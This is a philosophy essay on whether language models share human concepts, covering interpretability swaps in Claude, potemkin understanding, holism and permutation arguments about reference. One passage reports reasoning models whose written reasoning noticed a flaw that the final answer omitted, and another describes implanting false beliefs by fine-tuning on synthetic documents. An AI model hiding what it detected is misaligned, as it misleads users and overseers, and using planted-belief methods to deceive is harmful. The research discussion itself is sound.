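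This requirement, like a conceptual role, concerns both a state's causes and its effects. Geiger and colleagues warn, however, that loose standards for the translation may allow too many claims about what a system represents. A researcher who can choose any translation, however contrived, could find many different algorithms in the same network. A positive result is therefore stronger evidence if she fixed the translation before the experiment.

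### What happens when spider becomes ant

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, carried out interventions of this general kind on Claude models. They looked for states that dispose a model to output a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ they calculated a matrix:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The vector h_ℓ,t contains the activations at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final,t′ contains those at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The derivative is a matrix that measures how a small change in the first vector changes the second, and E is the average over positions in a thousand varied prompts. Combining the averaged matrix with the network's final step, which turns vectors into scores for tokens, gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Averaging removes most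 of what is peculiar to any one prompt and leaves a general tendency to output the token. The researchers don't adjust these directions to fit the task they later study.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 outputs "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its direction is active in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the other activations unchanged, the model's most probable answer became "6".

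They repeated the experiment on 50 prompts that required an unspoken intermediate step. The swap made the appropriate new answer the most probable one in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of its depth. This is as expected if the model used the concept to reach the answer, and it is evidence against the possibility that the "ant" direction simply contains some of "6", so that the swap inserts the answer directly.

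A concept's role also includes many inferences. Gurnee and colleagues therefore replaced a model's internal state for France with its state for China in prompts that asked for the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answers for China. They then tested sixteen such questions about countries, months, animals and number words. Swaps of normal strength redirected the answer in 76 of 192 trials, and swaps of double strength in 101. They worked best for countries and worst for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers through states that this method doesn't detect. The France example is closer to a conceptual role than any similarity between vectors, because one state affects several conclusions as the concept would, but the results varied widely across the full set of tests.

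The method also separates inference from fluent output. In one experiment the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal states. When asked to name a famous author in the language of the passage, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages. The model therefore seems to use different states to write Spanish than to draw conclusions about it. According to Anthropic, which develops the models and published the research, Claude still conversed normally when the researchers blocked the kind of states altered in this experiment altogether, but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

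Similar geometry also doesn't guarantee similar inferences. The researchers constructed vectors for unspoken concepts by a separate method and split each vector into a part made up of word directions and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it alone redirected the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers held the concept's word directions at their normal values. Two models could therefore have very similar vectors overall and still differ in the small part that matters most for these inferences.

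Another of their experiments bears on Bender and Koller's emphasis on intentions. Piantadosi and Hill thought that language models probably plan in some implicit sense. When Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "night", the direction for "fight" was active before the model wrote the second line, which ended "the coming fight". When the experimenters replaced the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended "the morning light". The planned rhyme had influenced the word before it, which changed from "coming" to "morning". This falls well short of an intention to tell someone something, but it is part of planning a sentence.

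### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Other studies suggest that the roles in language models can be disjointed. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, begin with how examinations work for people. A student who can define a haiku can normally recognise one, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways and a good question will expose them. Mancoridis and her co-authors call a minimal set of questions S a keystone if it satisfies the following condition for every interpretation f that a human might have:

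If f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

An interpretation of a concept sorts strings into correct and incorrect uses of it. A model has "potemkin understanding" of a concept if its interpretation matches the correct one on keystone questions, which are used to test whether people understand the concept, but differs elsewhere. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but completed a poem with words that didn't rhyme. It then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

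The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Of the definitions, 94.2% were correct. They then tested how well each model applied the concepts it had defined correctly:

| Task | Reported rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it is or isn't an example | 0.40 | 40% |

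The figures in the first row differ because the researchers doubled the error rate for yes-or-no questions, so that pure guessing would score 1.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises this doubling but halves the rates for all three tasks, although the researchers had doubled only the first task's rate. Its other objections are better. Students often memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition is a doubtful keystone even for people. The study also had no human comparison group and relied on the researchers' judgement that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. Even so, the post's author doubts that people would go wrong as often as the models did.

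A model could fail these tests because it has a slightly wrong concept that it uses consistently. To check for this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, to classify what they had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, which suggests that it produces slant rhymes, for instance, using something partly disconnected from what it uses to recognise them. But o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, contradicted itself less than 2% of the time. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures may not hold for current systems. The tests also examined only the models' answers, not the internal states that led to them.

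Newer studies of reasoning models point to another kind of disconnection, between a model's written reasoning and its final answer. *RPCBench* (2026) tested models on requests for recommendations that contained a faulty premise. Of the responses whose written reasoning detected the fault, 26.9% gave no sign of this in the final answer. This doesn't show that the detection had no effect, since a shop assistant may also notice a customer's mistake and say nothing. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) provides a clearer case, because the task was to judge whether definitions were correct. In 78 cases, two reasoning models accepted a falsified definition that at least one model without such reasoning rejected. Sometimes a model accepted the definition even though its written reasoning mentioned the flaw.

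Errors like these don't prove that a model lacks the relevant role. People with the concept of a sonnet also write defective sonnets, and someone can be disposed to draw an inference without drawing it every time. But when a model defines a concept correctly yet regularly misapplies it, the connection between defining and applying is weaker than in a competent person, and that connection is part of the concept's role.

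For some concepts, language models have part of the right conceptual role. The evidence is strongest for Claude's concepts of countries, where altering one internal state appropriately changes several of the model's conclusions. It is weaker for number words and for concepts such as slant rhyme, at least in the models tested. Even for countries, the experiments covered only four questions. A person who has been to France can also use the concept to recognise the country from a train window and to decide to go back.

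## Holism and the sharing of concepts

An internal state of a language model might play only part of the role that the concept of France plays in a person's thinking. The model then shares the person's concept only if that part includes whatever determines the concept's content. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argue that conceptual-role theorists have no principled way to say which parts of the role determine content. The apparent result is holism, the view that the content of each state depends on its relations to all, or nearly all, of the system's other states. On that view, neither a language model nor another person shares a given person's concept of France.

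### From role to holism

The argument for holism takes three steps, as Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, present it. Two more lead to the conclusion about sharing:

1. The inferences in which a state takes part at least partly constitute its content.
2. No principled line separates the inferences that constitute content from the rest.
3. Therefore, all of a state's inferences constitute its content.
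4. No two thinkers draw all the same inferences.
5. Therefore, no two thinkers have a state with the same content.

The second premise comes from Quine, who doubted that there is a sound basis for distinguishing analytic truths, which are true by virtue of meaning alone, from synthetic truths, which also depend on how the world is. This distinction is the obvious place to draw the line. "Bachelors are unmarried" looks analytic, and "Bachelors dislike commitment" is synthetic if true. Block (1996) explains in *Holism, Mental and Semantic* that an experiment tests a claim only together with many background assumptions, and scientists may give up any of them when a prediction fails. "Atoms are indivisible" once looked like a definition, since the Greek word means "uncuttable", but physicists gave it up without concluding that there were no atoms.

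The step from the second line to the third is weak. Block points out that nobody can say exactly how many hairs separate a bald man from one who isn't, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. Fodor and Lepore also distrust slippery slopes of this kind. Yet Block thinks the argument is "onto something". If an inference must be analytic to constitute content, and no inference is analytic, then none constitutes content. That is as much a problem for a theorist who says all inferences constitute content as for one who says only a few do.

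Fodor and Lepore don't accept holism. They think its consequences are a reason to doubt the first premise. Fodor's view is atomism, on which a state gets its content from its relation to the world, independently of the thinker's other states. He accepts the consequence that a mind could have just one belief.

### Disagreement, learning and retraining

Suppose someone accepts the sentence "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon" and later rejects it. She now draws different inferences with "Bernini" and "lead", so on the holist view the claim she rejects isn't the one she used to accept, and it seems that she can't change her mind. Two people who argue about Bernini don't really disagree either, because each is talking about a different claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014), drawing a new conclusion changes what a person's words mean, so her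 argument uses them in one sense in the premises and another in the conclusion.

The consequences for AI systems are just as odd. An update to a network's weights typically changes many of its output probabilities slightly. If each of these changes counts as a change in role, every update alters every content. An engineer who corrected a model's figure for the population of Madrid would also change its concepts of prime numbers and haiku. Two training runs that started from different random weights would produce models with no content in common, and only exact copies would be sure to share their contents. A discovery about what one model's states represent would, strictly speaking, be no evidence about what the next version's states represent.

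Psychology faces a similar difficulty. Fodor and Lepore give the example of a law that the belief that one is in immediate danger causes the release of adrenalin. If no two people have the same belief about danger, the law can't generalise across people. Block replies that a law can generalise over contents without naming any. For example, whatever the goal and the action, someone who wants the goal and believes the action is necessary for it will try to perform the action. He compares the claim about adrenalin to the claim that large slippery rocks on mountain tops can damage cars below, which is true but isn't a law of physics. Senor (1992), in *Two-factor theories, meaning holism, and intentionalistic psychology*, likewise argues that a psychology of beliefs and desires could survive even if no two people were ever in the same state.

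Block's reply works for very general laws. But many of the questions researchers ask about people and language models concern particular contents, such as whether two models both represent a user as being in danger. Holists can answer these questions only with rougher generalisations, which Block admits are not laws.

### Putnam's argument from different programs

Hilary Putnam was among the first philosophers to propose that the mind is like a computer program. His original argument was that a human being, a robot and a creature with a silicon chemistry could all have the same belief, so the belief can't be a particular physical state. In 1988 he turned this argument against his own theory:

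1. Thinkers with different programs can share a belief, for example that there are a lot of cats in the neighbourhood.
2. If the belief were a particular computational state, every thinker who had it would be in that state.
3. Therefore, the belief is not a particular computational state.

The first premise rests on the claim that people form beliefs holistically. One neighbour infers from the noise at night that there are a lot of cats, and another infers it from the disappearance of the songbirds. What each counts as evidence, and how each acts on the conclusion, depends on many of their other beliefs. The two need not share any computational step, let alone one that every possible thinker shares.

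A defender of the computational view could reply that the different programs are equivalent in some way that matters for belief. Putnam answers that this equivalence would have to cover every physically possible organism in every environment, and that no physically possible intelligence could discover it. His answer does not prove that no such equivalence exists, but it gives us reason to doubt that we could find a computational definition of a belief in one language model and apply it to all others.

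Putnam and the holist agree that conceptual roles differ between thinkers. The holist infers that thinkers share no contents. Putnam takes it as obvious that they share some, so he infers that content isn't a computational role. He thinks only the practice of interpretation settles whether two people mean the same thing. In *Computational psychology and interpretation theory*, he rejects a claim Zenon Pylyshyn made in conversation, that cognitive psychology is impossible without a well-defined notion of sameness of content. A drawback, on Block's account of Putnam's position, is that translation depends partly on the interpreter's values, because the interpreter has to decide how much weight to give to reference and how much to role.

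### Counting only some inferences

A conceptual-role theorist can resist the second premise by saying which inferences determine content. Peacocke proposes those that a thinker finds compelling without further reasons. Paul Horwich proposes the basic regularities that explain the rest of a word's use. Both criteria give a plausible result for "and", because the rules for introducing and eliminating the word seem both compelling and basic.

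Ordinary nouns are harder. In *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality* (1993), Block considers which analytic truths could fix the meaning of "cat". Cats are animals, living beings and grown-up kittens, but dogs are animals, living beings and grown-up puppies. The two lists have the same form, so they don't distinguish cats from dogs unless we already understand "kitten" and "puppy". We could add what cats look like, but then it would be hard to justify leaving out that dogs bark. So even if Quine was wrong about the analytic/synthetic distinction, it would not give the theorist enough to fix the meaning of "cat".

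Horwich's criterion looks more promising for neural networks, because researchers can test which states explain which outputs. For instance, changing Claude's internal state for France changes several answers at once, so the regularities that involve that state are reasonable candidates for basic ones. Another model may or may not have the same basic regularities, and someone would have to say how much variation to allow.

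David Lewis allowed for variation directly. Suppose three inferences, A, B and C, are closely tied to the word "if". Instead of requiring all three, we can require any two:

(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)

Suppose that having a concept requires accepting at least two of three inferences, A, B and C. A person who accepts A and B and one who accepts B and C then both have the concept, although they disagree about A and C. But the more lenient the requirement, the greater the risk that some other concept also meets it. The theorist also needs a reason for choosing these three inferences.

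Other proposals change which beliefs or inferences count. Akeel Bilgrami counts only the beliefs relevant in a given conversation. If a host offers a guest sugar for her coffee, it matters that both believe sugar is sweet, but not what either believes about the sugar trade. This works less well when they disagree about the thing they are discussing. Brandom's normative version counts the inferences people ought to draw, which vary much less than those they do draw. But some correct inferences still change with the facts. Today it may be correct to infer from the fact that something is gold that an ounce of it is worth less than an ounce of platinum. Next year that inference may be incorrect because prices have changed, although "gold" will hardly have changed its meaning.

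### Dependence without constant change

Even if every inference helps fix a state's content, a difference in inferences need not change that content. Similarly, the winner of an election depends on all the votes, but one voter can usually change sides without changing the winner. *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis* (Jackman 1999) draws this distinction between holism and the "instability thesis" that any difference in inferences changes content. The usual objections about disagreement and changes of mind apply to the instability thesis, which a moderate holist can reject.

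In mathematical terms, the function from roles to contents may be many-to-one:

C = f(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

Suppose a state's content C is a function f of all the inferences, r₁ to rₙ, in which the state takes part. The content then depends on each of them, but f can still have the same value for many different sets of inferences. A language model could therefore keep its concept of Madrid through thousands of weight updates.

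This reply shows that the original argument has a gap between its third and fifth lines if "constitute" means only "help to fix". Theorists who identify content with role can't use the reply, because on their view any difference in role is a difference in content. It is open to those who think, like Chalmers, that role explains why a state has its content, but they still have to specify f. Until they do, we can't use the formula to tell whether two particular models share a concept.

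### The rattling snake

Fodor and Lepore have another objection, which doesn't depend on how odd holism seems. Languages are compositional: the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. This would explain how people can understand sentences they have never heard, and why a language that can express the thought that John loves Mary can also express the thought that Mary loves John. Fodor and Lepore argue that inferential roles don't combine this way, so they can't be meanings.

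In Block's version of an example from Fodor and Lepore, someone infers "This is dangerous" from "This is a rattling snake". She doesn't think that snakes in general are dangerous, or that rattling things are. The inference seems to come from her beliefs about rattling snakes, and the roles of "rattling" and "snake" don't supply it. A theorist could exclude the inference because it isn't analytic, but this requires the analytic/synthetic distinction, which Quine attacked. Fodor and Lepore conclude that it is inconsistent to identify meaning with role while also holding that meaning is compositional and rejecting that distinction.

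Block answers that the role of "snake" can include the inference from "This is a snake" to "This is dangerous if it rattles". The role of "rattling snake" then does follow from the roles of its parts. He makes the point precisely by assigning two sets to each sentence:

value of a sentence = ⟨inferences to it, inferences from it⟩

value of a word = the set of values of all sentences that contain it

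Someone who has the value of "snake" can use it to look up every sentence about rattling snakes. Block calls this "hyper-compositionality", because each word carries information about all the others.

The same answer works for roles that consist of conditional probabilities. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 snakes rattle, and that 9 of those 10 are the only dangerous snakes. The probability that a snake is dangerous is 9 ÷ 1,000, or 0.009, but the probability that a rattling snake is dangerous is 0.9. Fodor and Lepore take such a contrast to show that the second figure doesn't come from the parts. But the role of "This snake is dangerous" includes that sentence's probability on every supposition, so it already includes the probability of 0.9 on the supposition that the snake rattles.

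Block's reply shows that holistic roles can be compositional in the mathematical sense. It doesn't explain how people understand new sentences, because nobody learns "snake" by memorising all the sentences that contain it. Block acknowledges this and says that a psychological theory has to explain how people do it. So compositionality alone doesn't refute holism, but a holist can't use hyper-compositionality to explain the ability that made compositionality attractive.

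### Accepting holism

Few philosophers simply accept that nobody ever disagrees, but some accept a form of holism and try to make its consequences tolerable. Rapaport, for example, adopts a holistic theory for computers that process language. Block goes further and argues in *An Argument for Holism* (1995) that ordinary learning changes content. His argument concerns narrow content, the kind that internal duplicates must share, and he leaves open whether such content exists.

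Bruce and Walter are ten years old and exactly alike inside. They live in different parts of Ruritania, where "grug" means beer in Bruce's dialect and whiskey in Walter's. Both know the same few things about grug, such as that it is a brownish liquid, that it makes grown-ups act funny and that people often serve it before dinner. Since the boys are duplicates, "grug" has the same narrow content for both. By the age of twelve, each has learned what the word means in both dialects. Bruce now knows that "grug" in his own dialect refers to a cheap drink that comes in cans, and that "grug" in the other dialect refers to an expensive one that comes in litre bottles. For him, the two words differ in narrow content as much as "beer" and "whiskey" do for us.

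Bruce's word for whiskey has the same narrow content as Walter's, because the boys differ only over which dialect is their own. So Bruce's home word now differs in narrow content from Walter's home word. The two home words had the same narrow content when the boys were ten, and since then the boys have only learned some ordinary facts about drinks. Yet the narrow content of at least one word has changed, and since the cases are symmetrical, both have changed.

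Hartry Field, who devised a similar argument, rejects the assumption that sameness of narrow content between two people is the same relation as sameness within one person. Without that assumption, the comparison of Bruce with Walter fails. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports a milder holism than the one Fodor and Lepore warn their opponents about. Block claims only that a *substantial* difference in beliefs about grug changes the content of "grug", not that learning any unrelated fact changes a concept.

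### Similar contents

Perhaps thinkers don't need exactly the same contents. Harman and Block suggest judging contents by how similar they are, instead of simply as the same or different. On this view, a woman who changes her mind about Bernini rejects something very similar to what she used to accept, and this similarity may be all we need to make sense of her reasoning. Block compares this to replacing plain belief and disbelief with degrees of belief, but he concedes that nobody has specified the dimensions along which meanings are more or less similar.

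The natural way to measure how similar two people's concepts are is to count the beliefs they share, but similarity of content seems to presuppose identity of content somewhere else, an objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Fodor and Lepore. Two people seem to have similar concepts of a cat because both believe that cats are mammals and make good pets. But they share the belief that cats are mammals only if they mean the same by "mammal", and a holist denies that they do. One reply is to match beliefs by what they refer to, which makes similarity depend partly on the world outside the thinker. The encyclopedia also notes that two people's concepts of the same thing may not be similar at all. Someone who has never been to Omaha may have almost no beliefs about the city in common with a person who grew up there.

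Paul Churchland proposed measuring the similarity of concepts by distance rather than by counting beliefs. He treated the activity of a neural network as a position in a space with one dimension for each unit, where similar concepts are close together. Fodor and Lepore asked how to match the dimensions of two different networks. Without a match, the distance between a point in one network and a point in the other is meaningless. But if we match dimensions by what they represent, for example by finding a dimension for size in each network, we again assume that the two networks have some of the same contents.

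In 2000, the cognitive scientists Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered that we can compare two networks without matching their dimensions, by measuring the distances between states within each network and then comparing the two patterns of distances. They trained networks to classify colours, using different input codes and different numbers of units, and found that many of the networks arranged the colours in similar ways.

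In a small example of the comparison, network A has two units and network B has three. Each number in the table is the activation of one unit when its network processes the word on the left.

| Word | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 4) |
| wolf | (4, 1) | (2, 3, 6) |
| trout | (4, 7) | (6, 5, 2) |

No unit in A behaves like any unit in B, and B even has one more. To find the distance between two states, we square the differences between their activations, add the squares and take the square root:

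- dog to wolf: √(3² + 0²) = 3 in A, and √(1² + 2² + 2²) = 3 in B
- wolf to trout: √(0² + 6²) = 6 in A, and √(4² + 2² + 4²) = 6 in B
- dog to trout: √(3² + 6²) = √45 ≈ 6.7 in A, and √(5² + 4² + 2²) = √45 ≈ 6.7 in B

The patterns are identical, although the axes have nothing in common. The measure also allows for degrees of similarity. If further training changed B's distances to 3.2, 5.9 and 6.8, their correlation with A's would still be about 0.998. A holist could say that B's concepts had changed only very slightly.

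The table's first column lists the words, so we knew which states to compare. Because the three distances differ, we could have recovered the pairing without the words, by finding the only one that preserves all the distances. This is much harder with thousands of states and imperfect similarity, but recent work suggests that it is sometimes possible. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated between the embedding spaces of different language models, which contain the vectors that the models assign to whole texts. They trained a program to do this without ever giving it both models' vectors for the same text. They trained it to produce vectors that resembled the second model's, and to return roughly the original vector after translating there and back. The translations were close to the second model's actual vectors for the same texts, even when the models had different designs and training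 data.

This result supports the hypothesis of Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) that networks represent the world more similarly as they grow larger and more capable. It also directly answers the demand for a way to match dimensions, since the program found a match without anyone specifying what the dimensions represent. But the models learned from text that people wrote about the same world, often much of the same text, so their similarity may partly reflect common sources. A pattern that two networks share may also fit more than one set of things in the world.

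A more immediate difficulty for a conceptual-role theorist is that two models could score high on overall similarity and still draw different conclusions, as the experiments on Claude suggest. A better measure would compare what happens in each model when researchers change corresponding states.

### Implanting a false fact

Studies that implant a false fact in a model come closer to such a test, because they show how far one change in belief spreads. Suppose engineers train a model to say that the Louvre is in Lyon. If the model has absorbed this as a person would, it should also tell people who want to visit the Louvre to take a train to Lyon, and it should leave the museum out of a walking tour of Paris. Its answers on unrelated topics, such as haiku, should stay the same.

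Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) found that editing a model's weights to change a single fact often failed to change related answers consistently. Stewart Slocum and colleagues (2025) confirmed that such edits tend to be shallow, but found that fine-tuning a model on many artificial documents that treated a false claim as true often worked much better. The models then used the claim in problems several steps removed from it and often maintained it when challenged. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile, and the models' internal states still differed between these claims and what the models had learned in the ordinary way.

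In the experiments, a shallow edit makes the model produce a new sentence about the Louvre but leaves most of its inferences about the Louvre unchanged, whereas the deeper training changes many of them together. Strict holism treats the two cases alike, because it implies that changing even one inference changes all the model's contents. A theory can capture the difference if it allows degrees of similarity between contents, or if it counts some inferences for more than others.

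## Why internal structure leaves reference open

Researchers can compare the patterns of relations in two networks without knowing what any state in either network is about. Even a complete map of which states in a system resemble, cause or exclude which others wouldn't be enough to work out what the states refer to, because the same pattern of relations fits many different sets of things.

### Four compass points

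A device might have four internal states, a, b, c and d, which are related as the compass points are. State a is opposite c, b is opposite d, and any two states that aren't opposite are neighbours. We could take a, b, c and d to stand for north, east, south and west. But we could also rotate the assignment by a quarter turn, so that a stands for east, b for south, c for west and d for north. Under both assignments, opposite states stand for opposite directions and neighbouring states for neighbouring directions.

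There are 24 ways to assign four directions to four states, and 8 of them preserve both relations. State a can stand for any of the four directions, c must then stand for the opposite one, and b can stand for either of the two that remain, which gives 4 × 2 = 8 assignments. Each state stands for north in two of them.

A reshuffling of the states that preserves every relation among them is a symmetry of the structure. Asymmetric relations can remove symmetries. Suppose the device also passes from a to b, from b to c, from c to d and from d to a, but never in reverse. If these steps stand for clockwise turns, only the four rotations remain. Now suppose a is always more active than the other states. No reshuffling preserves all these relations, so each state has a unique place in the structure.

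We still can't tell which state refers to north, because we don't know what the extra activity stands for. If it marks the direction a compass needle points, a refers to north, but if it marks the direction of the midday sun as seen from Lisbon, a refers to south. Both interpretations fit everything inside the device, so the asymmetry distinguishes a from the other three states without determining which direction a refers to.

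### Shuffling the referents

Putnam's permutation argument extends this point to a whole language. An interpretation I assigns each name an object in some domain D, and each predicate the set of objects to which it applies. A permutation π sends every object in D to an object in D, so that no two objects go to the same place and every place is filled. We can use π to define a new interpretation J:

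J(c) = π(I(c)) for every name c

J(F) = {π(x) : x ∈ I(F)} for every predicate F

For a predicate that relates two things, such as "is north of", we replace each pair (x, y) with (π(x), π(y)).

Since π never sends two objects to the same one, J(c) is in J(F) exactly when I(c) is in I(F), so simple sentences keep their truth values. Sentences built with "not" and "and" keep theirs too, because their truth depends only on the truth of their parts. The same holds for sentences with "all" and "some", because π rearranges the domain without adding or removing anything. Every sentence therefore has the same truth value on J as on I.

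Take a domain of three cities, and let π send Madrid to Toledo, Toledo to Paris and Paris to Madrid:

| Expression | Interpretation I | Interpretation J |
|---|---|---|
| "Madrid" | Madrid | Toledo |
| "Toledo" | Toledo | Paris |
| "Paris" | Paris | Madrid |
| "is a capital" | Madrid, Paris | Toledo, Madrid |

On the ordinary interpretation, "Madrid is a capital" is true because Madrid is one of the two capitals. On J, "Madrid" refers to Toledo and "is a capital" applies to Toledo and Madrid, so the sentence is still true. "Toledo is a capital" is false on both interpretations, since on J "Toledo" refers to Paris and "is a capital" does not apply to Paris.

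The permutation shuffles only the referents that we assign to the speaker's words. Nothing inside her changes, and all her inferences from one sentence to another stay the same, so the argument threatens any theory on which short-arm conceptual roles determine reference. Chalmers thinks the ease of such permutations helps explain why attempts to ground all content in inference stalled in the 1990s. The underlying problem, he says, is that inference relates mental states to one another, whereas truth conditions relate them to the world.

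We can't exclude J by asking what would be true in other circumstances, because we can permute the objects in every possible world. Putnam claimed that there is always a second interpretation that makes the same sentences true in every possible world, provided that at least one predicate applies to some things but not to others. Barr, in *Note on a Theorem of Putnam's*, reports an exception that Ed Keenan discovered. If a language's only predicate expresses identity and the domain is finite, no other interpretation makes the same sentences true. Each object is identical only to itself, however we shuffle the objects. Barr proves that Putnam's claim holds for infinite domains. The exception doesn't help a theory of content much, because a permutation can change what "Madrid" and "cat" refer to.

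According to PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument*, Putnam regarded indeterminacy about whether "cat" refers to cats or cherries as an absurd consequence of metaphysical realism, the view that even an ideal theory of the world could be false. A metaphysical realist has to explain what rules out such shuffled interpretations.

### Newman's objection

The permutation argument preserves the sentences' truth values. A related argument shows that we can also make false sentences true by choosing their interpretation. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) credits the mathematician Max Newman with anticipating this argument in a 1928 article on Bertrand Russell's theory of perception.

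Consider the claim that there are four things related in the same pattern as the states of the compass device. This may sound informative, but any four things will do. Take a spoon, the Moon, the Louvre and a cat, and let them correspond to a, b, c and d. In mathematics a two-place relation is just a set of pairs, so there is a relation that holds between the spoon and the Louvre, between the Moon and the cat, and between nothing else. It has the pattern of "opposite". We can construct the other relations in the same way. In general, a purely structural claim has this form:

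∃R₁ … ∃Rₖ S(R₁, …, Rₖ)

The claim is that some relations, R₁ to Rₖ, together form the structure S. If S is consistent, any large enough collection of things satisfies this claim, so we learn almost nothing from it except how many things there are.

The Ramsey sentence for the miniature theory of mechanics avoided this problem because it kept words such as "velocity" and "spring", which already had their ordinary meanings. Lewis calls this kind of definition local descriptivism. Global descriptivism applies the method to the entire vocabulary, so that all words together refer to whatever makes the total theory true. Lewis considers it refuted, because any world with enough things in it can make any consistent theory true.

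A similar theory of content for language models would fail for the same reason. Suppose a model's states referred to whatever made its claims true, and engineers trained it to hold that the Louvre is in Lyon. As long as its claims were consistent, some interpretation would make them all true, perhaps one on which its state for Lyon refers to Paris. The model could then never be wrong about where the Louvre is, but the possibility of error is part of having content.

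Putnam argues that observation does not fully determine what our words refer to. He assumes that words such as "red" and "touches" already apply correctly to everything people can observe. An ideal theory that agrees with all these observations is consistent, so by Gödel's completeness theorem some interpretation makes it true. We can then put the real observable things in the appropriate places in that interpretation. The result fits every observation, but words for unobservable things, such as "electron", can still be interpreted in several ways. If observation fixes only what our words for sensations refer to, then even "cat" and "dog" can be interpreted in several ways.

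This matters for models that process images. If a camera fixes the reference only of a model's states for pixel patterns, the model's state for cats can still be reinterpreted as being about something else. If the camera can connect a state with the cat itself, we have to explain why the state is about the cat rather than the pixels.

### Causes and "just more theory"

Putnam argues that we can't exclude the shuffled interpretations by appealing to causes, even though cats often cause people to think of cats and cherries seldom do. He says a causal account of reference is just more theory, so its predicates can be reinterpreted along with the others. Suppose we add the sentence "Cats cause people to use the word 'cat'". If a permutation replaces cats with cherries but leaves people and words unchanged, "causes" will stand for some relation between cherries and uses of "cat", and the added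 sentence will still be true.

The standard answer, which Lewis shares with Michael Devitt and others, is that a correct interpretation has to fit the causal relations themselves, not merely make the causal theory true. If causal relations fix reference, they do so whatever the word "causes" refers to, just as an anchor holds a ship in place whatever the crew's word "anchor" refers to.

A sceptic can ask what determines the reference of "causal relations" in this answer, and ask the same about every further answer. Lewis admits that nobody can win a debate under these rules, but replies that "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another." He thinks Putnam's rejoinder is tempting because people assume that their own decisions determine reference. If they did, a causal constraint would hold only because people had stipulated it, and the stipulation would indeed be more theory. Lewis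 concludes that reference can't depend wholly on what we say and think. He also asks why Putnam exempts supposed supernatural powers of grasping objects from the objection. If seeing and holding a cat isn't enough to refer to it, a mysterious mental grasp of it should do no better.

Lewis's distinction applies to machines as well. A language model trained on philosophy articles can state the causal theory perfectly, but this doesn't make its states refer to anything. On that theory, reference depends on whether the states stand in the right causal relations, even if the model doesn't represent those relations.

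This answer establishes only that causal relations can constrain reference, and they may not constrain it enough. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, considers a perceptual symbol whose function is to respond when one thing stands in a certain spatial relation to another. Take the relation of being above. We can define a shuffled relation, above\*, with a permutation f:

x is above y if and only if f(x) is above\* f(y)

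If f swaps a cup and a saucer, for example, the saucer is above\* the cup exactly when the cup is above the saucer. So whenever something is above something else, something is above\* something else, and vice versa. A symbol whose function is to respond to one kind of situation therefore seems to have the function of responding to the other kind too. Williams sees a way to avoid this result if causation or function can distinguish between facts that necessarily go together, and allows that more traditional causal theories of reference may help. Without such a theory, causal facts could determine when a whole perceptual state is correct but leave open what its parts refer to.

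Harman's long-arm roles offer a similar solution, since they extend to things in the world. But relying on them means accepting that internal structure alone doesn't fix reference.

### Natural properties

Lewis prefers another constraint. He thinks some things and classes are better candidates for reference than others because they correspond to objective similarities and differences in nature. The class of silver things is a better candidate than the class of metal things, which is better than the class of green things. The class of "grue" things, which are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise, is worse still. Most classes are random jumbles, and they are far worse candidates than even the class of grue things.

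A random permutation of everything in the world would make "cat" apply to a jumble of unrelated things. On Lewis's account, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between choosing natural referents and making our theory true. A theory can then be false, because the interpretations that would make it true may require classes that are too unnatural. Lewis regards properties such as mass and charge as the most natural. The class of cats is less natural, but its definition in terms of those properties would be far shorter than that of a jumble.

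Putnam called this talk of elite classes "spooky". Lewis replies that physicists already aim to discover which properties are fundamental, so anyone who believes in physics should accept that some classifications are better than others. He concedes that the right balance between naturalness and truth is vague, and that some indeterminacy will remain, since the attached parts of a rabbit are hardly less natural than the rabbit. Naturalness also doesn't distinguish between equally natural candidates. Judy and her identical twin Trudy are both people, so naturalness alone gives us no reason to take "Judy" to refer to one rather than the other.

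Williams argues that naturalness matters because the correct interpretation of a thinker is the one that makes her most responsive to reasons. If Sally sees several red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do so, her conclusion is a sensible explanation of what she saw, but it would explain nothing if her concept of red stood for a jumble. Imogen Dickie objects with a case in which a demon moves the balls as it pleases. Redness explains nothing there either, so it seems to have no advantage over the jumble. Williams replies that Sally's explanation is false but still reasonable, because her mistake comes from misleading evidence and not from poor reasoning.

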